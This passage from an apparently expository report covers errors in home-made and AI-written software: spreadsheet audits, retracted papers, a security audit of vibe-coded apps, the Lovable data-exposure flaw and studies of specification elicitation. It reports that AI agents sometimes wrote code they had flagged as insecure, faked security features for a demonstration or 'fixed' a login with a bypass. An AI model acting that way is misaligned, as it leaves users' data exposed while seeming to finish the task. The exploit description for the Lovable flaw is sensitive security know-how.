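Real errors also cluster in a few spreadsheets. In the audit with developer interviews, the 25 spreadsheets had an average of 4.7 errors each, but two of them held 66 of the 117 errors. Nine had none, including all five from one small consulting firm. If the errors had fallen at random on spreadsheets of equal size, fewer than one in a hundred would have been clean. An average error rate therefore exaggerates how many spreadsheets are faulty, because some authors are much more careful than others and some spreadsheets are much larger.

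Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of missed errors because the researchers know the right answer. In the experiments that Panko tabulates, 998 people built 1,170 spreadsheets from written problems, and 51% of the spreadsheets were wrong. Most had only 25 to 50 cells, which by the formula above implies an error rate of 1.4% to 2.8% per cell, close to the range for real spreadsheets.

Powell and colleagues warn against applying laboratory results to business spreadsheets, which are typically large, built by a team over a long period, and used repeatedly, while laboratory spreadsheets are small, built quickly by one person, and rarely used. This objection is fair for a company's financial model, but one-off software resembles the laboratory spreadsheets in all these respects, so the experiments are more relevant to it.

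Error rates for ordinary code can also help estimate the number of faults a program starts with, which is the main gap in Bishop and Bloomfield's reliability bound. Panko reports errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines across four large collections of industrial data. At those rates, a thirty-line script would start with an expected 0.6 to 1.1 faults. After several stages of professional testing, about 0.1% to 0.3% of lines still have errors, or 0.03 to 0.09 faults in thirty lines. The most favourable case in the reliability table above, an expected 0.1 faults, is therefore roughly what a short script would have after thorough professional testing. An untested first draft by a human programmer would have several times as many.

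### How confident the authors were

People who build faulty spreadsheets usually think they are correct. In a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould, nine experienced developers built 27 spreadsheets. 63% of the spreadsheets had errors, and every developer made at least one. On average, the developers described themselves as "quite confident". Panko (2008) notes in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* that this was four on a five-point scale and might mean only moderate confidence.

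Panko asked 80 business students to build a two-year income forecast and estimate the probability that they had made an error. Thirty-five worked alone and the rest in groups of three. Those working alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made an error. The groups estimated 13%, and 27% of their spreadsheets were wrong. Working in groups greatly reduced errors but hardly changed the students' estimates. When the experimenters showed one class the results and asked who thought their own spreadsheet was correct, well over half the students who had worked alone raised their hands.

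Panko attributes this overconfidence to a lack of feedback. Expert bridge players, who analyse the result of every hand, judge their chances well, while blackjack dealers, who have no need to, do no better than lay people. Someone who never discovers that a spreadsheet was wrong has no reason to become less confident, and the same applies to people who rely on AI assistants.

Many spreadsheet authors check their work by seeing whether the results look reasonable. Panko calls this a "whiskey cure", after a popular cold remedy that doesn't work. In experiments, it has worked a little better than that. Galletta and colleagues planted errors in spreadsheets and found that people caught about half of them, whether they could see the formulas or only the numbers. But these people knew they were looking for errors.

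An experiment by Teo and Tan, which Powell and colleagues summarise, is closer to ordinary use. Participants built a spreadsheet and later changed some of its inputs to answer "what if" questions. Only 13 of 70 corrected any errors then, and the changes introduced new errors. This suggests that a lone user notices few of their own program's failures, and so benefits much less from using it than the basic reliability bound implies.

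### Whether the errors mattered

These audits are good evidence that faults are common in software that people write for themselves, but much weaker evidence of how often those faults led to bad decisions. Powell and colleagues note that finding this out would require researchers to follow a problem through an organisation and work out how much of a poor outcome the spreadsheet had caused. They found essentially no research of this kind.

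The available evidence is mostly anecdotal. The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group collects reports of errors, such as a school that lost £30,000 because someone had entered numbers as text, and police applicants who were told they had passed a test they had failed because someone had sorted the spreadsheet wrongly. These reports can't show how often spreadsheets cause harm, since nobody counts the ones that did none. Professional auditors told Panko in interviews that about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors, while KPMG reported "major" errors in 91%. The two figures probably use different definitions of a serious error.

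The researchers in the Powell audit saw no sign that important spreadsheets were better. One of the best scheduled staff at a medical practice, where a mistake would have done little harm, while error-prone ones calculated a financial firm's tax liabilities, which were in the billions of dollars. Some developers did seem to spend their effort on the errors that mattered to them. They already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" and had left it because the answer was close enough or nobody used it any more.

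### A protein in mirror image

A fault in a home-made program led Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute in California to publish five incorrect papers. The first, published in 2001, described the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves substances across the membranes of bacteria. It attracted considerable attention because related proteins help bacteria resist antibiotics. The laboratory published the other four papers, on MsbA and a second protein, EmrE, by the end of 2005.

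Crystallographers work out a protein's shape from the way its crystal scatters X-rays. The scattered beams come in pairs that differ slightly in strength, and the sign of the difference helps distinguish a structure from its mirror image. Chang's program, which prepared the measured strengths for later steps, swapped the two members of each pair. The resulting map was a mirror image of the protein. The researchers fitted a normal protein chain into it, which put essentially every atom in the wrong place.

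Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, investigated why nobody had noticed the sign error. He reversed the sign in data from two other proteins and ran standard software on them. The usual quality statistics were almost the same as for the correct data. The error makes the spirals in the protein turn the wrong way, which would be hard to miss in a detailed map but is very difficult to see at the coarse resolution of the first MsbA study.

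The one warning was the model's suspiciously high error on data held back from the fitting. Chang's group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which lowered the error by seven percentage points without making the structure any more correct.

Other scientists had doubts from the start. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". In 2003, The Scientist's *A tale of two transporters* reported that researchers were puzzled because the structure disagreed with that of a related protein. Proof came in September 2006, five years after the first paper, when Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Switzerland published a detailed structure of another related protein. Chang traced the conflict to his program, and his group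 retracted its three papers in *Science* that December, with the other two retractions to follow. By then other researchers had cited the five papers 729 times.

Some of those researchers had evidence that the structures were wrong. *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007) quotes the biochemist Gregory Petsko, who wrote that a number of scientists could not publish results that contradicted the structures, and that a funder turned down at least one investigator's grant application because of such results. Chang told Gawrylewski that he had not questioned the software at the time. Outsiders could not easily have done so either, because the program's source code was unavailable. Jeffrey recommends using widely deployed, well-tested programs.

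### A script that depended on file order

The Willoughby–Hoye scripts had many more users, but their fault lasted about as long. Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published them in 2014 to help chemists identify molecules with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). NMR produces a characteristic signal, called a chemical shift, for each atom. A molecule can take several shapes, each with its own predicted shifts. The scripts average the predicted shifts, giving more weight to more common shapes.

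The weights and the shifts were in separate sets of files. The script paired the files by their order in each set, without checking that each pair described the same shape. Suppose a molecule spends 90% of its time in a shape with a shift of 2.0 and 10% in one with a shift of 3.0. The correct average is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.1. If the two sets are in different orders, the script swaps the weights and returns 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 2.9, which looks just as plausible.

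The order depended on the operating system. According to Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts*, the scripts gave correct results on Windows 10 and macOS Mavericks but incorrect ones on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and on macOS Mojave. Someone who always used Windows 10 might never have had a failure, but upgrading an old Mac could have caused an unchanged script to start giving wrong answers.

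A second user, Yuheng Luo, exposed the fault in the summer of 2019. Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaii, was checking results that Philip Williams's group had obtained for compounds from cyanobacteria. Bender (2019), in *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published Studies*, reports that Luo's numbers did not match the group's, and that colleagues then ran the script on their own computers and found that the answer depended on the system. According to the header of the corrected script, *nmr-data_compilation.py* (Willoughby, Luo and Sun, 2019), the original dates from August 2013 and the fix from August 2019. The new version sorts the files before pairing them and warns the user if they might not match.

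The fault took six years to find and weeks to fix, and word of it spread widely. In *A Cautionary Tale* (Edmon, 2019), Harvard's computing service told chemists to recheck their results, and a public registry of research software added a warning to its entry for the scripts. Nobody knows how many published results were wrong. The original paper had 158 citations, but some of the citing authors never ran the script, and researchers rarely report which operating system they used.

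In both cases the program ran normally and produced a believable answer, and someone found the fault only by comparing that answer with a second one. Chang's critics needed a new protein structure from another laboratory for this comparison, but Luo used only an earlier run of the same calculation. The owner of a one-off script could make a comparison like Luo's by running the script on a second computer or changing the order of its input files.

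### Differences from AI-written programs

These audits measured errors by people typing formulas and code, and an AI assistant may make different mistakes. In one of Panko's experiments, 23% of the errors were slips such as pointing to the wrong cell, which an assistant might make less often. Another 31% were omissions, where people left out something the problem required. An assistant can avoid omissions if the request is complete, but if the user forgets to mention a cost, the program will probably leave it out.

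People who build spreadsheets also understand their own work. Most developers in the Powell audit could quickly see that a formula was wrong once the researchers pointed to it. Someone who asked for a program and cannot read code would have to trust the auditor or the assistant. A spreadsheet displays the result of every formula, so its developer can see where a total starts to go wrong, while a generated program may show only the final number.

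## Audits of applications written by AI

Auditors have also begun to examine AI-written programs, though so far they have mostly looked for vulnerabilities, faults that an attacker can exploit. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 public web applications written almost entirely by AI and found at least one vulnerability in 182 of them (91%).

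### How they chose and audited the applications

Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for traces left by two AI coding tools, Claude Code and Lovable. They found 74,800 repositories, each holding one project's files and the history of changes to them. They dropped any with almost no documentation, fewer than 500 lines of code or fewer than ten recorded changes, and applied a few similar filters, which left 38,078. They then kept only the 9,041 applications where an AI had made the first change and at least 90% of all changes, and had written at least 90% of the lines.

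Most of the applications were large and written quickly. The median application had 8,254 lines, and its first and last changes were about eight days apart. About 96% were web applications, and 984 of those were running at a public address. The researchers picked 200 of these 984 at random.

Two AI agents audited each application, each using two different sets of security instructions. Their 800 reports listed 11,150 possible vulnerabilities, many of them duplicates. Merging the duplicates and removing any that a human had introduced left 2,125. Another agent then checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, where possible by sending a harmless request to the live site. This left 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed each case independently and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

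About 44% of the 2,125 distinct findings therefore failed the later checks. Someone who asks an agent to audit their own program should expect many false alarms, and may not be able to tell which findings are real. The agents seem to have missed few vulnerabilities. Two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications by hand and found nothing new, which gives a miss rate below 15% by the 3/*n* rule. The agents also found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities in a practice application.

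The researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities as critical or high severity. The most common type was broken access control, which lets people see or change things they shouldn't. It made up 29% of the vulnerabilities and affected 64% of the applications. Applications of up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities and those over 20,000 lines averaged 12.4, but the small ones had about four times as many per line.

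Deng and colleagues did not audit human-written applications in the same way, so their results can't show whether AI writes less secure applications than people do. The 91% also includes applications with a single minor flaw.

### Eight ways the flaws got in

For each vulnerability, two of the researchers read the code, its comments and its change history to work out how it arose. They sorted the causes into eight "failure modes" in three classes. Memory defects occur when the agent loses track of a security task, objective defects come from putting a working program ahead of a safe one, and knowledge defects occur when the agent or the user doesn't recognise what security requires.

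| Class | Failure mode | Share of vulnerabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change | 9.3% | New pages check for a key, but 11 older functions don't |
| Memory | Forgotten task | 4.2% | A note says to add a password check later, and nobody does |
| Objective | Built for a demonstration | 14.7% | "Encryption" that anyone can reverse |
| Objective | Side effect of a repair | 8.4% | A login error "fixed" with a second login that bypasses the first |
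| Knowledge | Hidden security rule | 55.5% | Text from outside goes into a web page without a safety check |
| Knowledge | Step left to the user | 6.1% | The user publishes a database backup along with the code |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | 1.1% | Code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist |
| Knowledge | Insecure instruction | 0.8% | The user asks for a secret key to be protected with a simple letter-shifting cipher |

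More than half the vulnerabilities came from hidden rules, which are requirements that the user did not state and that can be missing without visibly affecting the program. These vulnerabilities resemble the omissions in Panko's spreadsheet experiment.

Hallucinations probably account for so few vulnerabilities because code that relies on something nonexistent usually breaks, and somebody fixes it. In the example in the table, the call to the missing function did cause an error, but the surrounding code handled it, and the program silently kept running without effective encryption.

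### Do better prompts and models help?

Deng and colleagues also tested whether agents would repeat the same mistakes. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, covering every failure mode except hallucination, and restored each program to its state before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent to add the same feature, three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. The baseline condition used a mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. Each of the other conditions changed one thing about the baseline.

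| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent software includes security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
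| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

The researchers replayed only requests that had already led to a flaw, so the 25.7% is not the share of all requests that produce one. The comparisons between conditions are more useful. Adding a few words to ask for production-ready code more than halved the rate. Asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped, and it made no difference to hidden rules, which returned in 24.2% of runs with or without the review request.

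The detailed request produced the worst results. It described how to build the feature but omitted the security requirement. The researchers' reading of the logs suggests that the agents followed the instructions more literally and used less of their own judgement.

Results also varied by chance. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition, the three identical runs did not all have the same result. In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk in its log but still wrote the insecure code, often adding only a warning or a comment.

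### What the audit leaves out

The sample would have excluded the bill splitter, because it has far fewer than 500 lines. It would also have excluded most scripts that people run only once and all private tools. A private script gives strangers much less to attack than a public website, so the 91% figure probably overstates the security risk of such programs.

However, people don't always know that their program is public. The security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with tools from four companies, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. One of the others was a personal app for planning a couple's holiday in Belgium, which included their hotel and dinner reservations. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. However, Base44, one of the companies,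 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose.

The audit also excludes wrong answers that aren't security flaws. A program that gave everyone a total that was 10% too high could have passed. There seems to be no comparable audit of wrong answers in personal programs written by AI. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) is the closest, an experience report on prototypes that the researchers and their teams built with AI. In one prototype, analysis results did not display correctly. Each time the developers asked the assistant to fix this, it added hundreds of lines of code without solving the problem. They then read the code and found a simple mismatch between two parts of the program. In another prototype, the assistant rewrote one component to use a different login method, and the components that depended on it stopped accepting users.

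Waseem and colleagues do not estimate how common such faults are. They also describe only failures that they noticed, so their report provides no evidence about wrong numbers that look plausible, which are the main worry with one-off software.

### One missing rule on 170 websites

If an AI makes the same mistake in many separate programs, finding it in one could help the owners of the others. The best-documented example is a flaw in websites built with Lovable, listed in public vulnerability databases as CVE-2025-48757.

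A Lovable site runs mostly in the visitor's browser, which sends requests straight to a database, often one hosted by the company Supabase. Each request carries a key that any visitor can see, so the key can't keep strangers out. The site relies instead on row-level security, database rules that determine which records each visitor may read or change. If these rules are missing, a visitor can change a request for one record into a request for all of them, and the database will send them.

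Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, discovered the problem on 20 March 2025 on a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) recounts how he extracted the email addresses of about 500 users. He reported this publicly, and Lovable denied that there was a problem. The next day he and a colleague, Kody Low, ran a script on 1,645 sites from Lovable's showcase. It found inadequate rules on 170 of them (10.3%), exposing data that included payment details and secret keys for other services. The script checked only home pages, so the true number may have been higher.

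Palmer had a commercial reason to criticise Lovable, but he wasn't the only person to find the flaw. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that another engineer found personal debts and home addresses on several Lovable sites in 47 minutes that April. Ten days later, Lovable released a security scanner. According to Palmer, it checked only that a rule existed, so a rule that lets everybody read everything would have passed. In May he returned to the first site and added his own record, marked as paid, without paying.

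Palmer published the flaw on 29 May. His technical description, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), lists the fixed versions as "None" and advises owners to review the rules for every table in their database, which few people who need Lovable would know how to do. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 in its own entry, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), marks the flaw as disputed and records Lovable's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data.

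An owner using their site normally would never have seen any sign of the flaw. Two people who knew what to look for found it on 170 sites in about a day, because the same request worked on all of them.

### Package names that don't exist

AI models also repeat mistakes in the names of packages, the ready-made code that programs download from public registries such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Usually the download fails and the user finds out immediately. But anyone can register an unused name. In an attack known as slopsquatting, someone uploads harmful code under a name that models tend to invent and waits for people to install it.

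Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. On the same requests, commercial models from 2024 had averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. The five models invented 2,282 different package names in total, including 104 that all five produced.

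*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that the package names newer models invent tend to be one-offs that other models don't repeat. Churilov's figures agree for most names, since every model repeated only 104 of them, less than 5% of the total. But those 104 account for 2,699 of the 6,363 times a model mentioned an invented package, or 42%.

Attackers have made little use of this so far. About six months later, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

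### Is generated code more diverse?

Bruce Schneier argues on his blog, Schneier on Security, that instant software will make code much more diverse, and that this favours defenders. An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular program can use it against every copy, but a program written for one person may not have that flaw, and the attacker usually can't get its code to look for other flaws.

Schneier's argument is convincing if the alternative is millions of copies of one program. Palmer's script found the missing rules on about a tenth of the sites, whereas a flaw in a mass-market program would normally be in every copy of the same version. But the script relied only on how Lovable sites usually communicate with their databases, not on each site's code, so writing each site separately gave less protection than the argument suggests.

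Generated programs are less diverse than programs written by different people. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) asked 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming problems. It estimated the number of distinct algorithms in each set of solutions, using a score that ranges from 1, if all the solutions are alike, to the number of solutions, if no two are similar. Human solutions scored 14.27 on average, and the most diverse model's solutions scored 4.84. Prompting a model to vary its approach raised its diversity to about 70% of the human level. Combining ordinary solutions from all 24 models helped less, because the models tended to choose the same popular approaches.

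Different algorithms can still contain the same fault, for instance if every program misreads an ambiguous request in the same way. For reliability, what matters is whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs. A model by Eckhardt and Lee, two researchers in software reliability, explains why they often do. Let θ be the share of programs that fail on a given input. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on a random input is

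(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

In practice some inputs are harder than others, so the variance is above zero and the failures are not independent. Suppose 1% of the bills people enter are refunds, half of all bill splitters mishandle refunds, and every splitter handles other bills correctly. An average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two of these programs both fail on 0.25% of inputs, a hundred times the 0.0025% expected if failures were independent.

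In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to programs that 14 models wrote for three small mathematical problems. They paired the programs and counted a pair as failing only if both failed on the same input. Pairing could improve reliability, especially when the two programs came from different sources. However, the programs' failures remained correlated, and the gain depended on the problem, the programming language and the model's settings.

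Separately generated programs therefore share many faults, although a flaw in one may be absent from another. This weakens Schneier's argument about diversity but strengthens his argument, in the same essay, that defenders can share what they find. Each discovery can help more people when their programs have more faults in common.

### Correcting faults through the builder

Because programs written by the same AI assistant can share faults, the company behind the assistant may be able to do for one-off software what a maintainer does for a popular program. Suppose an assistant writes 100,000 bill splitters and makes the rounding mistake in a tenth of them. If each owner splits ten bills among three people, the faulty programs will fail about 67,000 times. Even if only one failure in a thousand leads to a complaint, the company will receive about 67 complaints about the same fault, much as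 Microsoft receives many crash reports about one bug.

The company could then improve the assistant so that it makes the mistake less often in future programs. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), letting models look up relevant information before answering reduced the share of invented packages among the Python packages they named from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented packages by monitoring the names as the model generates them. But many such improvements only make a fault less likely, unlike a maintainer's correction to a shared program. None of the conditions Deng and colleagues tried prevented every flaw from returning.

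A change to a service that many programs use can be more dependable. Supabase used to make every new database table reachable from the internet by default, assuming that a person would review it. Because AI agents now create many tables without that review, the company decided to keep new tables closed until somebody explicitly grants access. It scheduled the change for new projects from May 2026 and for existing ones from October (Supabase, 2026). A program that lacks the access it needs now gets an error message explaining what to add, so a silent fault becomes a visible one that an agent can often correct. Data can still be exposed if someone grants access to a table but forgets the rules about who may see which records.

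Companies can also check existing programs for flaws. Lovable (2026) now scans every app for missing access rules and similar problems when its owner publishes it, and can fix some of them automatically if the owner agrees. This basic scan doesn't look for logic errors. Replit goes further by emailing the owners of affected projects when a new vulnerability becomes known, and can have its agent prepare a fix (*Project Security Center*). The owner still has to apply the fix, publish the program again and pay for the agent's work. Replit also blocks known malicious packages by default, which protects users who don't know about slopsquatting.

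This approach has several weaknesses as a replacement for a user community:

- **Old programs often miss out.** Supabase's change leaves existing tables as they were. In 2026 a researcher reported that other users could read the chats behind some Lovable projects. The Stack quotes the researcher as saying that Lovable then protected new projects but left every existing one exposed.
- **Reports can fail to reach anyone who will act on them.** Lovable said that its outside partners had closed reports about the readable chats because they thought this was the intended behaviour. When Red Access reported exposed apps, Lovable and Base44 told Axios that they could not investigate properly without the apps' addresses.
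- **Searching requires access to people's programs.** Someone's tax script may reveal their income, and the chat in which they asked for it may reveal more. A company that keeps all this material to look for faults also creates something worth stealing.
- **Nobody can search a deleted program.** If a script ran once on its owner's computer, the company may have no copy and no way to contact the owner.

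Wrong answers are harder to check for in bulk than security flaws. The rule that strangers must not read private records applies to almost every website, so one scanner can check thousands of them. Whether Else's statement of operating costs is right depends on his lease and on how he and his family divide the bills, and no general scanner has that information. Some rules do apply widely, such as that shares must add up to the total, and a company that provides an AI assistant could learn them by collecting users' complaints from their chats.

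## User studies on stating what the program should do

Testing and machine-checked proof check a program against a specification, but neither can show that the specification itself is wrong. Only someone who knows what the program is for can notice that, and for a one-off program there may be only one such person.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title term to mean turning an informal request into conditions that a computer can check. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Keeping one copy of each number gives 1, 2, 3, 4, while removing every number that occurs more than once gives 1, 3, 4. An AI model will typically write a program for the first reading without mentioning the second. The conditions can be a few examples of inputs and outputs, rules that the program checks as it runs, or a full specification that the program can be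 proved to meet. Lahiri writes that only the user can judge whether the conditions are correct, whatever form they take.

### A wrong program or a wrong specification

A bill splitter that divides 1,000 cents into 333, 333 and 333 has a bug, because it violates the correct specification that the shares must add up to the bill.

Suppose the program returns 334, 333 and 333, charging the extra cent to whoever comes first in the alphabet. This meets the specification, but the user, who pays the restaurant and collects from two friends, had meant to cover any extra cents herself. Her specification is too loose because it allows results she doesn't want. It could also be too strict. If the three have agreed that the one who doesn't drink pays less, every program that follows their agreement will break the rule that no two shares may differ by more than one cent. An assistant that "corrects" its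 program to satisfy the rule will make it wrong.

Researchers call these properties soundness and completeness, but they use the terms inconsistently. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts every correct result, while *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls such a specification complete.

It is easy to miss that a specification is too loose. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, describe a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. Lahiri reports that expert reviewers rated a specification for finding the elements that two lists share as "strong", although an empty list satisfied that one too. Specifications that misread the problem may be more common than loose ones. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026)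 audited a benchmark's reference specifications, which are supposed to be correct. Apart from quirks of the formal language, which affected 48 problems, it found 21 specifications that misinterpreted the problem, 10 that were too strict or too loose, and 4 that omitted a special case.

### Which question to ask

An assistant can ask the user about anything the request leaves open, but a question is informative only if plausible programs would answer it differently. Suppose an assistant privately writes 12 drafts of the bill splitter. When three people split 1,000 cents, six drafts charge the odd cent to the first person, three charge it to the last, and three charge everyone 334 cents and add the extra two cents to the tip.

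Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, show how to compare possible questions. If *n* drafts are equally likely to be what the user wants, identifying the right one takes log₂ *n* bits of information. An answer *a* that leaves *n*ₐ drafts still leaves log₂ *n*ₐ bits to find, and the user gives that answer with probability *p*ₐ = *n*ₐ/*n*. The expected information from the question is the difference between log₂ *n* and the average of what remains, which simplifies to

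−Σ *p*ₐ log₂ *p*ₐ

| Question | Drafts matching each answer | Expected information | Most drafts that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should three people split 900 cents? | 12 | 0 bits | 12 |
| For 1,000 cents, should everyone pay 334? | 3 or 9 | 0.81 bits | 9 |
| For 1,000 cents, should the first person pay 334 and the others 333? | 6 or 6 | 1 bit | 6 |
| For 1,000 cents, who pays the odd cent: the first person, the last, or does everyone round up? | 6, 3 or 3 | 1.5 bits | 6 |

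For a given number of possible answers, a question is most informative when the answers divide the drafts into equal groups. More answers can provide more information but take more effort to consider, so Kobalczyk and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking. Other systems select questions by their worst case, shown in the last column. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) found that worst-case selection gave a better trade-off between rounds of questions and computing time than average-case or random selection.

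When Kobalczyk and colleagues had models guess an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, weighting the candidates by the model's own probabilities worked significantly worse than treating them as equally likely. A person who wants a program of their own may well want something unusual, so this seems a good reason to treat all drafts as equally likely too, rather than favour the one the model rates most likely.

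The measure ignores how much each answer matters. The question about the odd cent scores well, but its answer changes the result by about a cent per dinner. Asking whether the total already includes the tip might divide the drafts less evenly, and so score lower, but matter far more. According to Lahiri, ranking such questions by the mistakes they would prevent is an open problem.

### Asking only when the answer changes the result

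Drafts can also disagree because one of them has a fault. If a thirteenth draft returns 333, 333 and 333, asking the user whether a cent should disappear wastes her time. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such questions. A model proposes many questions, and their method discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes two plausible answers and three programs for each answer. The method runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs, and counts an output only if two of the three programs for an answer agree on it. It keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.

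The question "Who pays the odd cent?" would pass this check if at least one test bill doesn't divide evenly. Asking whether the friends prefer cafés or restaurants would fail, because the answer doesn't change anyone's share.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming requests that comes with the questions an assistant should ask. They used 419 incomplete requests and 80 complete ones, and allowed up to five questions per request. The table shows averages across four models.

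| Method | Needed questions that it asked | Questions asked that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to ask | 19% | 42% |
| Questions based on disagreements between drafts (ClarifyGPT) | 28% | 17% |
| CONTRA | 38% | 45% |

GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the needed questions on its own and 37% with CONTRA. An assistant that uses CONTRA will therefore still silently guess the answers to most of the questions it should ask.

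Good answers don't always lead to a better specification either. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) used 189 tasks in which one model asked questions, with a limit of three or ten, before another wrote a formal specification. A third model, which could see the correct specification, played the user. The best combination used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to ask the questions and GPT-5.6 to write the specifications, and raised the share of correct ones from 59.3% to 65.6%. When Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs, it did slightly worse than without any questions. A model can lose or garble an answer when it turns a longer description into formal conditions.

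### Judging examples: the TiCoder study

An assistant can show the user an input and an output and ask if the output is right, instead of posing a question in words. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research, generates such examples, picks the one that splits its draft programs most evenly between those that match it and those that don't, and discards the drafts that conflict with the user's reply. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested this with 15 programmers in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024).

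Each participant did three short tasks, such as finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list. Each task had five programs, four of them with faults that GPT-3.5 had made, and the participant had 15 minutes to find the correct one. Everyone used three versions of the assistant, one per task, in varying order. One version displayed all five programs. The other two first asked the participant about two examples and eliminated programs based on the answers.

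| What the assistant did | Correct decisions | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asked whether each example was right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Gave an input and asked for the right output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The increase from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the increase to 64% was not. Both versions that asked about examples significantly reduced mental load. The differences in time could have been due to chance.

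People asked to approve an answer may agree without working it out. In one example, the task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the correct answer, 0, approved it. When the assistant hid the answer and asked for one, half the participants wrote 3. Some of those who approved 0 might therefore have approved 3 too. In another task, though, everyone who saw an incorrect example with a capital letter in it rejected it.

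TiCoder assumes the user's replies are correct, so it discards every correct program if the user approves a wrong output. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip an example they aren't sure about.

The study's results probably overstate how useful the method would be for one-off software. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but the study's table lists six from industry and nine from academia. All of them could read and run the programs. The researchers gave them precise descriptions of the tasks, so nobody had to work out what they wanted a program to do. The researchers also chose examples that were sure to eliminate at least one faulty program.

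Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on standard programming problems, with a correct program answering in place of a user. On one set, GPT-4-32k's first choice of program was right 67% of the time without any examples, 82% after the simulated user approved or rejected one example, and 84% after five. Almost all the benefit came from the first reply, so users may not need to answer many questions. But the simulated user never made a mistake, so real users would gain less.

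### Choosing between descriptions

People may do better when they choose between descriptions of what a program does. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes Socrates, a tool that groups draft programs by their behaviour and turns the groups into multiple-choice answers. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, the choices might be a result with one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row.

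In one study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to give the right output for a specific input. The advantage was largest for image tasks, where people working from examples overlooked objects in the pictures. Average times were similar, at 48 and 56 seconds per question.

Small differences in accuracy matter when a program depends on several answers. If a program needs three answers and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all three right is 0.885³, or 69%, for multiple choice and 0.641³, or 26%, for examples. When the answers were always correct, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 test tasks, but the researchers had made sure the intended program was among the drafts, which an assistant can't guarantee.

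### Formal conditions in plain language

A formal rule covers every input, not just the handful of examples a user can approve. AI models can write such rules from a description. In one study that Lahiri cites, their rules caught one in eight of a large collection of real faults in Java programs. The user still has to judge whether the rules are right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports that even people who read code struggle with this. About two-thirds of the participants in its controlled experiment were professional developers.

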